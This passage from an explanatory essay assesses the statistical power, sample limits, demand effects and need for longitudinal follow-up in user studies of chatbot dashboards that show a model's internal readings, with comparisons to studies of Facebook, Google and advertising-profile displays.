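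Estimating how common a reaction is takes far more participants. Eight of the 19 people who used TalkTuner (42%) said the user model surprised them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 64% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Even if the 19 had been a random sample of chatbot users and everyone who was surprised had mentioned it, the true share could be less than a quarter or almost two thirds. For something that happened to one person in 19, such as the shortened trip, the interval runs from about 1% to 25%. Estimating the share who are surprised to within 5 percentage points would take about 375 people.

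Karny and colleagues described four participants in their 2026 experiment only to illustrate how people might arrive at their ratings. They picked two people for each kind of chart, all with especially high or low calibration errors. P146 had a static chart that showed the chatbot as very slightly empathetic. After P146 asked about retirement savings, the chatbot's empathy score dropped to −0.65 and stayed low, but the chart did not change. P146 called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it −0.7 for empathy. P234 also had a static chart, used it to guide the ratings, and gave almost the same ratings before and after the chat.

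A designer can learn from these two cases that some people will overrule an outdated chart and that others may stick to it. The cases don't show which reaction was more common among the 85 people who saw a static chart, because Karny and colleagues deliberately didn't count.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which that probability reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. For two separate groups it is roughly

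minimum detectable d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors from zero a result needs to reach significance, and 0.84, the number of extra standard errors the true effect needs for 80% of results to reach it. For paired ratings, the formula is 2.8 / √n, though the exact value is slightly higher for small samples.

| Comparison | Participants | Minimum detectable d | Size of d found |
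|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner, dashboard against plain chat | 19, each rating both | 0.68 | Significant, but tested with ranks |
| MIT 2025, trust with and without a chart | 42 and 38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| MIT 2026, calibration error with any chart and with none | 165 and 81 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| MIT 2026, calibration error with updated and static charts | 80 and 85 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| PatchLens, knowledge test against Transformer Explainer | 32 and 29 | About 0.7 | About 0.4, not significant |

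All four values in the last column are below the study's minimum detectable effect. Effects this small can still come out significant, as three of these did, but the study had less than an 80% chance of detecting each one. If the true effect on trust is 0.46, an identical repeat of the 2025 experiment would get a significant result only about 54% of the time. The same is true of the updated chart's advantage over the static one. A failed replication of either result would be weak evidence against it.

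Adjusting for a baseline session helps a small study detect smaller effects. When Karny and colleagues made this adjustment, the p-value for the updated chart's advantage fell from .037 to .018. If the adjustment only reduced noise, it lowered the minimum detectable effect for that comparison from 0.44 to about 0.38, which is still larger than the effect they found.

Turning the formula around gives the number of people a new study needs. For 80% power, each of two groups needs roughly 16 / d² participants:

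| True effect (d) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.36 | 122 | 244 |
| 0.20 | 394 | 788 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The row for 0.20 is realistic for trust, because the chart's effect on the change in trust in 2025 was only 0.18.

Other studies have calculated their sample sizes before recruiting anyone. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examined a new phenomenon with no earlier estimate to rely on, so the researchers planned to detect a d of 0.35. That required 130 people per group, and they aimed for 150 in case of technical problems. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a conventional "medium" effect and arrived at 53 people in each of six groups. That assumption would be risky for a dashboard study, because with 53 people per group it would have less than an even chance of detecting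 a d of 0.36.

Exclusions also shrink the sample. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), researchers simulated their planned analysis and found they needed 340 people, 85 for each of four kinds of AI support. In one of the paper's two studies, they excluded 209 of 551 people, or 38%. Of those excluded, 143 were in the group that had no AI support.

Losing more people from one group than the other is worse than losing many people overall, because those who remain in one group may be more patient or more skilled, even if the researchers assigned everyone at random. A dashboard study could easily have this problem if people given the plain chat window get bored and stop paying attention. A team that needs 122 people per group and expects to lose 15% of them should recruit 144 per group and report the losses for each group separately.

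### Why significant results tend to be too large

Small studies can mislead even when they find a real effect. Suppose a dashboard raises trust by a d of 0.2, and many teams each test it with 40 people per group. The standard error is about 0.22, so a team gets a significant result only if its estimate is at least 0.45. Any team that finds a significant rise in trust will therefore overstate the effect more than twofold, even if it runs the study honestly. About 14% of the teams will find a significant rise, and their estimates will average about 0.56, nearly three times the true effect. If journals and newspapers cover only those results, readers will conclude that dashboards have a medium-sized effect on trust.

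In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues drew attention to this problem in neuroscience with a widely cited paper on low statistical power. A year later, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed that researchers calculate, for any study design, how much a significant result would exaggerate the true effect on average and how often it would point in the wrong direction. In the example above, between 1 and 2% of the significant results would suggest that the dashboard lowers trust.

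Given the group sizes in the 2025 MIT experiment, the smallest significant effect in one comparison was d = 0.45, and the published effect is 0.46. For the updated chart against the static one, the threshold was 0.31 and the published effect is 0.32. Neither estimate is necessarily inflated, but if a true effect were much smaller, it could have been significant only if the study overestimated it. The evidence that any chart differs from no chart is stronger, because the effect of 0.36 is further above its threshold of 0.27.

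Using an unadjusted published effect to set the next study's sample size would be a mistake. A team that takes 0.46 at face value will recruit 150 people in total. If the true effect is half as large, the team will probably fail to detect it and may conclude that the first study was wrong. Planning for half the published effect would take about 300 people per group. The smallest effect that would justify the dashboard is a better basis than either number, because it doesn't depend on chance in an earlier study.

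### When a study finds no difference

The gap of 1.22 questions on the PatchLens knowledge test was well below the 2.20 that the study could reliably detect. People may have learned about equally well from the two tools, or too few people may have taken the test to show which tool was better.

To show that two tools are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide what difference is too small to matter, say one question in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first tool is better by more than one question and one to rule out that it is worse by more than that. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits. For PatchLens the interval runs from about −2.5 to 0.1, so the study could have shown equivalence only if a difference of more than two and a half questions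 were considered too small to matter. If the tools really were equal, a study would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing it to within one question.

The result also depended on a handful of participants. The gap shrank from 1.22 questions to 0.54 when Lincroft and colleagues put back the six people they had excluded. The exclusions had made their own tool look worse, so nobody could suspect them of making the exclusions to flatter PatchLens. But in another study, the same freedom to exclude participants could turn a disappointing result into a publishable one, and readers would have no way to tell.

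Preregistration limits this freedom if the plan specifies the main outcome, the analysis and the exclusions. The plan should also specify when to stop recruiting. If a team checks its p-value after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it falls below .05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The concept bottleneck team also recruited in batches, but continued until every group had at least 85 eligible people, a rule that does not depend on the results.

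Karny and colleagues write that future replications of their 2026 experiment would benefit from preregistration. Preregistration wouldn't give a small study more statistical power, though, and planning the sample size carefully doesn't replace it. The responsibility experiments had a power calculation but no preregistration.

### What more participants would not change

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes the kind of people in the sample. Suppose that 40% of people at universities and 70% of everyone else would be surprised to learn that a chatbot has a user model. A study of 1,900 people from universities would produce an interval from 38% to 42%, which would be too low for the public. All 19 TalkTuner participants had a degree, nine had a doctorate, and all had used a chatbot before. Only two were over 35. Recruiting another 200 people like them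 would not have shown whether the probes work for older people without degrees.

The participants in the 2026 MIT experiment were more varied, with ages from 18 to 76, but they all lived in the United States and took part in online studies for pay. The PatchLens team accepted only people with at least a moderate interest in how generative AI works. That makes sense for a teaching tool, but a chatbot company would also need to know about people with no interest in the subject, who may never look at a panel.

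Karny and colleagues also told everyone to watch how the chatbot's personality changed and to "actively try to form a mental model of the AI's behavior". The instruction was the same with and without a chart, so it can't explain the difference between the groups. But a chart may do less for someone who is thinking about a rash or a tax form and isn't trying to study the chatbot.

Novelty probably increased attention too. People with the updated chart rated it as more "leading edge" than people with the static chart did (d = 0.35), and said they had looked at it more often (d = 0.68). Each person used a chart for only ten minutes. A larger study of the same length would measure first impressions more precisely, but it wouldn't show how often people look at the chart after several weeks.

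The number of chatbots matters as much as the number of people. All 246 participants talked to the same small model, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may apply only to that model. TalkTuner also used a single model. A team with a budget for 240 people could assign 40 to each of six chatbots and show a dashboard to half of each group. The results for each chatbot would be imprecise, but the team would learn whether the effect varies greatly between chatbots.

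#### The wish to please

Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Nicola Dell and colleagues measured this in 450 interviews in Bangalore for their 2012 paper *"Yours is Better!"*. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, they were 5 times as likely to prefer it. People still preferred the interviewer's version after the team had made it obviously worse.

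The effect was probably weaker in the TalkTuner study, where most participants were students or researchers and had less reason to defer to the team. But they rated how much they would like to use the dashboard after a session with people who were clearly interested in it. A modest wish to be encouraging could account for some of the difference between the dashboard and the plain chat window. A larger sample would not have removed this bias, since the Bangalore study found it in interviews with 450 people.

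Online experiments remove the pressure to please a researcher in the room, but participants can still guess the study's purpose, especially if their group sees an elaborate animated chart and then has to rate how helpful it was. Researchers can reduce this bias by having someone unconnected with the design run the sessions, by presenting two dashboards without revealing which is theirs, or by giving the control group a sham display that looks equally impressive. Test questions with right answers are less vulnerable than ratings, because a participant who wants to please still has to know the answer.

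### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

A study with 19 people has limits, but it provides evidence from users, which most papers on explainable AI lack. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to find 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation or human feedback in their titles or abstracts. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

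The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers their search selected, and the search terms did not include "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. The search would also have missed TalkTuner, whose title and abstract contain none of the required phrases about explainable AI or about testing with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten human tests, the share would be only 7%. Narrower reviews give higher figures. One, cited in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), found user studies in 22% of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020. For the better-known part of the literature, about a fifth is a more believable estimate than 0.7%, but it still means that most methods went untested.

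Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many didn't say who the participants were or whether they knew the researchers, so readers couldn't judge whether participants had a motive to call the method good. Some evaluations only asked people whether they thought something was explainable. Others compared the new method with an explanation that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic, which can show at most that the method is better than a flawed explanation.

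Pooling many studies can make up for each one's small size. The 2024 field study describes an analysis that pooled 97 user studies from 2018 to 2022. In that analysis, explanations made people more likely to believe their mental model of a system was correct, but it remained unclear whether explanations raised trust. The dashboard studies are too few and too different to pool this way, but the pooled result is a reason to expect almost any display to raise self-rated understanding.

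Pooling studies doesn't help when their conclusions go beyond the people studied. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size and that most papers extended their conclusions to people unlike their participants. They found no evidence that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples. The TalkTuner paper has the same weakness. When describing their participants, Chen and colleagues warn that most had a background in science or technology and that readers should interpret the results accordingly, but their conclusion refers to an effect on "people's attitudes" without repeating the warning.

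## Checking whether the change lasts and alters behaviour

All four main dashboard studies measured people within a single visit. PatchLens users took their knowledge test right after using the tool, and participants in the 2026 MIT experiment rated the chatbot minutes after talking to it. A company that adds a panel to its chatbot needs to know what users will believe a month later and whether they will do anything differently. Older studies of displays that showed people what an algorithm had inferred about them come closer to measuring this, though they relied heavily on participants' own reports of their behaviour.

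### What a follow-up has to add

In a delayed test, people answer the questions again a week or more later, without the display. They then have to rely on their own beliefs, whereas with the display in front of them they could simply read the answer from it. The control group has to take the delayed test too, because everyone forgets something in a week. Karny and colleagues could easily have added a third session to their 2026 experiment, a week later and with no charts for anyone, to measure how much of the improvement lasted.

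A transfer test uses a new chatbot or a new task. For example, researchers could show people a chart for the role-play persona, then ask them to predict the traits of a chatbot with a different system prompt. People who had learned how prompts affect a chatbot should do better than the control group, while those who had only memorised the first chatbot's scores would not. The new chatbot needs its own answer key, because people can apply what they learned about the first one where it doesn't hold. Norman's calculator users mixed up similar devices, and a person who has watched one chatbot flatter its users may wrongly assume that the next one will.

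Logs record what people do, such as how often they open the panel, whether they correct a wrong guess about their age, and whether they check a doubtful answer. The team has to decide beforehand which actions count as good use, because someone who opens the panel twenty times a day may find it useful or be struggling to understand it.

### Facebook's hidden filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users about the algorithm that chooses which posts appear in their news feed. To find out who knew about the algorithm, the team asked participants whether a friend's public story would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook hid any posts. Participants then used FeedVis, a tool that listed everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had actually shown them. Some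 had drawn painful conclusions from the missing posts. The paper's title comes from a participant who had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign that they weren't close.

The team e-mailed all 40 participants two to six months later, and 30 replied. According to the paper, 83% of them reported changing their behaviour, but nine of the 30 reported no change in how they used Facebook, which would make the figure 70%. If the ten who didn't reply had changed nothing, the share among all 40 would be between 53% and 63%.

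The e-mail may have influenced the answers. It asked whether people had changed anything in light of what they had learned, and gave examples such as liking more posts or sorting the feed by "Most Recent" instead of "Top Stories". Thirteen people said they had started using the feed's settings, and most of them used the sorting options named in the question. The study had no logs to confirm this and no control group to show how many people would have found those settings anyway. The e-mail also didn't repeat the question about Sarah, which would have been a simple test of whether people still knew about the filter.

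The follow-up is more informative about attitudes. Nineteen people had expressed dissatisfaction or even anger when FeedVis revealed the missing posts, but 24 of the 30 who replied later were at least as satisfied with the news feed as before the study. One respondent had stopped using Facebook and wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to". First reactions can evidently fade, so the unease some TalkTuner participants expressed may not predict how they would feel after a few months with the panel.

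People did not seem to learn about the filter just by using Facebook for a long time. Those who knew about it had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than those who didn't, but they visited it about 27 times a day, compared with 7 for the others, and all of them had adjusted their feed's settings. Curious people may simply be more likely to visit often, change settings and find out about the filter. Still, it would be unwise to assume that people will learn from a panel just because it stays on their screens for months.

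People can also know that a filter exists without knowing how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* also reports interviews with 40 Facebook users who saw alternative displays of their feed. It identified ten "folk theories" about how the algorithm chose posts, some of them unexpected. Chatbot users may likewise remember that a chatbot has a user model but invent their own account of how it gets its information. Facebook users can visit a friend's page to confirm that the feed hides posts, but chatbot users have no similar way to check a dashboard.

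### Google's record of its users

Google's My Activity page lists a user's past searches, videos watched and places visited, and lets them delete entries or stop the collection. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, asked 153 people how concerned they were about Google's data collection, both before and after looking at their own page. In between, participants explored the page for two minutes and answered questions about some of the entries. The whole study took participants 26 minutes on average.

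Concern fell for 40% of people, stayed the same for 45% and rose for 15%, even though about a third said Google had collected more than they expected. Farke and colleagues suggest that the page made people feel more in control. That is plausible, but the study had no control group, so some of the fall could be due to answering the same question twice. The team acknowledges that only a randomised trial could rule out other causes.

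The paper also says that people who began extremely concerned were 303 times more likely to reduce their concern than people who began unconcerned. This seems to misread the regression. Its coefficients imply that people who were very concerned before seeing the page were much more likely to be very concerned afterwards too, as one would expect.

When asked about the future, 37% of participants said they would change their settings and 26% said they would use Google differently. The abstract combines these into a single figure of 25%. Nobody checked what participants did afterwards. One participant said, "I'm unlikely to delete things a month from now."

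Three quarters of participants said the page helped them understand what Google collects, but the study did not test their understanding. A fifth suspected that the page left things out, and one TalkTuner participant suspected the same of the chatbot's panel. A dashboard could similarly reassure people by showing a few harmless readings, whatever else the model represents. But their concern may not fall as readily, because a probe's reading is an estimate they may dispute, whereas they can recognise a search they made last week.

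### A week with an advertising profile

Advertising companies guess people's interests from the websites they visit, and some have pages that list these guesses. Farke and colleagues describe research in which Emilee Rader and others showed people the interests that Google and Facebook had inferred about them. Many understood the list as a description of what they had done, but struggled to see it as a prediction of what they would want in future. TalkTuner users could make a similar mistake if they read "older adult" as a summary of their messages and miss its effect on the next answer.

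In *Oh, the Places You've Been!*, Weinshel, Wei and colleagues (2019) studied a display of this kind for a week and collected logs. Their browser extension recorded which companies were tracking a user and estimated what interests those companies could have inferred. They randomly assigned 425 people to one of six versions of the extension. The fullest version showed trackers and interests over time, while the two control versions showed either a general text about advertising or the person's browsing history with no mention of tracking.

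The share of people who agreed that they understood how companies choose ads rose from 70.1% to 82.8%. The rise did not differ significantly between versions, so a few paragraphs of text, or just a second questionnaire, may have done as much as the full display. Answers to questions about which information companies use hardly changed, partly because most people had got them right at the start. The displays did help people estimate how much tracking took place, which a counter can show directly.

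After the week, 71% of people with the full version said they were more likely to use private browsing. People with the full version reported a significantly greater increase in this intention than either control group. But most people in every group said they would protect their privacy more, and Weinshel and colleagues suspect this was partly because they wanted to give the right answer. The extension could detect whether people had installed popular ad blockers, and repeating that check a month later would have shown whether they acted on their intentions.

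The logs also show that the typical participant opened the main dashboard only three times during the week of access, and that most clicks came during the final survey, which began by asking people to explore the extension. The study is therefore more like a single visit than its length suggests. A chatbot panel beside the conversation is harder to overlook than an extension behind a toolbar button, but a long dashboard study should still report how much people used the display without being asked.

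### Inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories

The display in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) is the closest of these to TalkTuner's panel. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their conversation histories, and a language model drew conclusions about their identity, personality, relationships and other matters. In a 90-minute session, each person rated about a dozen of these conclusions. They picked half themselves, and the system picked the rest from those it classed as most sensitive.

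Participants were mostly curious and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. The 23 conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but not surprising. If surprise causes some of the discomfort, people may be more comfortable with the same display on their second or third visit, but a single session can't test this.

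People judged 166 of the 215 conclusions accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. They were also more comfortable with the AI company using the information (3.75 on average) than with advertisers using it (2.58). Asking dashboard users only "Are you comfortable with this reading?" would miss that difference.

The conclusions came from a separate program that analysed the text of old conversations, not from ChatGPT's activations. They show what a language model could infer about someone, but ChatGPT may never have represented any of it. One participant responded to a conclusion that she might be socially isolated by saying, "Oh, my God, it knows." She may have left believing that ChatGPT knew this about her, though the study had no evidence that it did. Asking participants where the conclusions came from, at the end and again a month later, would have shown how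 common that belief was.

### Predicting a model without using it better

Even people who understand a system correctly may not use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw the weight the model gave to each feature, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were virtually identical in all versions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

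In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions much better than people with the other versions (roughly d = 0.9, calculated from the published t-value). But they followed the model no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version. The two groups differed by about 0.06 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excludes a difference much above 0.25. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

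The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people with the clear model, who could see that weight, corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it, although seeing it might be expected to help them notice the problem. The table gives approximate values of d, calculated from the published test results, with positive values meaning that people with the clear model corrected the mistake less.

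| Experiment | People compared | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices reduced to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: People estimated the price before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: No warning about the unusual layout | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: With a warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The third and fourth experiments support this, since the harm disappeared when people had studied the apartment first or when a message pointed out the layout. The evidence is weaker for a second apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The harm was significant without the message (d = 0.35) and not significant with it (d = 0.16), but the difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

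The third experiment used a measure that would suit a dashboard study, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. In a chatbot study, researchers could ask people to estimate a number before and after reading the chatbot's answer, then compare how far they moved towards good and bad answers with and without the panel.

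These experiments give designers of chatbot dashboards serious cause for concern. The apartment model was far simpler than a chatbot, and its weights fully and correctly described how it worked, whereas a panel shows a few estimated readings. The task also differed, because a sycophancy score could point directly at a problem, as the successful warning did, while the weights left people to find it themselves. To test whether a panel helps or hinders people trying to spot errors, a team could have the chatbot make a few false statements and count how many people notice them with and without the panel.

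Understanding, trust and good use can change separately, so a team that wants to claim all three benefits has to measure each one. People who were given the clear apartment model were better at predicting its output but no better at using it. Google's users became less concerned but did not show that they had learned anything accurate. In the 2025 MIT experiment, people with the chart reported more trust but did not design their chatbots differently.

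### Following chatbot users over time

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed people through repeated sessions with a dashboard of a chatbot's activations, or to have measured the effects of such a dashboard in public use. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of AI models, has an interactive demonstration that tracks how far a model departs from its usual assistant character, but Karny and colleagues describe the site as a tool for researchers and other technical users. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people chatted with a bot called Day, and researchers then revealed its workings in three stages during an interview. Some participants began to suspect that behaviour they had taken as personal was programmed. But they saw the bot's workings only after the conversations, so the study can't show how a live display would have affected them.

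Studies of chatbots without dashboards show that repeated sessions are feasible. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, 60 people completed an average of 12.9 of 13 scheduled sessions. The control group wrote more per session than the group whose chatbot had data from a wearable device. If a dashboard also changed how much people wrote, the groups would differ in how much practice they had with the chatbot as well as in what they saw, so a team should report both.

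The length of a study depends on what the team expects to change. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research that recommends at least four weeks, because changes may not follow a straight line. A control group is essential throughout, because in *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every version of the experiment found the chatbot more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions.

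Records of ordinary chatbot use can cover far more people and longer periods than experiments. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that such records also reflect natural behaviour better, but aren't designed to separate cause from effect. Users who choose to open a panel are probably more curious or more suspicious than those who don't. A company could solve this by giving the panel to a random half of its users and comparing everyone in the two halves, including people who never open it.

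A long study also needs to recruit extra participants to allow for dropouts. Three quarters of Eslami's participants answered the e-mail, but only 153 of the 447 people who qualified for the My Activity study completed it.

The product may also change before the study ends. Farke and colleagues report that Google rebuilt one of the pages being tested during an earlier pilot study of about 100 students. Companies update chatbots often, and a probe trained on one version may be inaccurate on the next. A team should therefore use the same version throughout or recheck the probes after every update.
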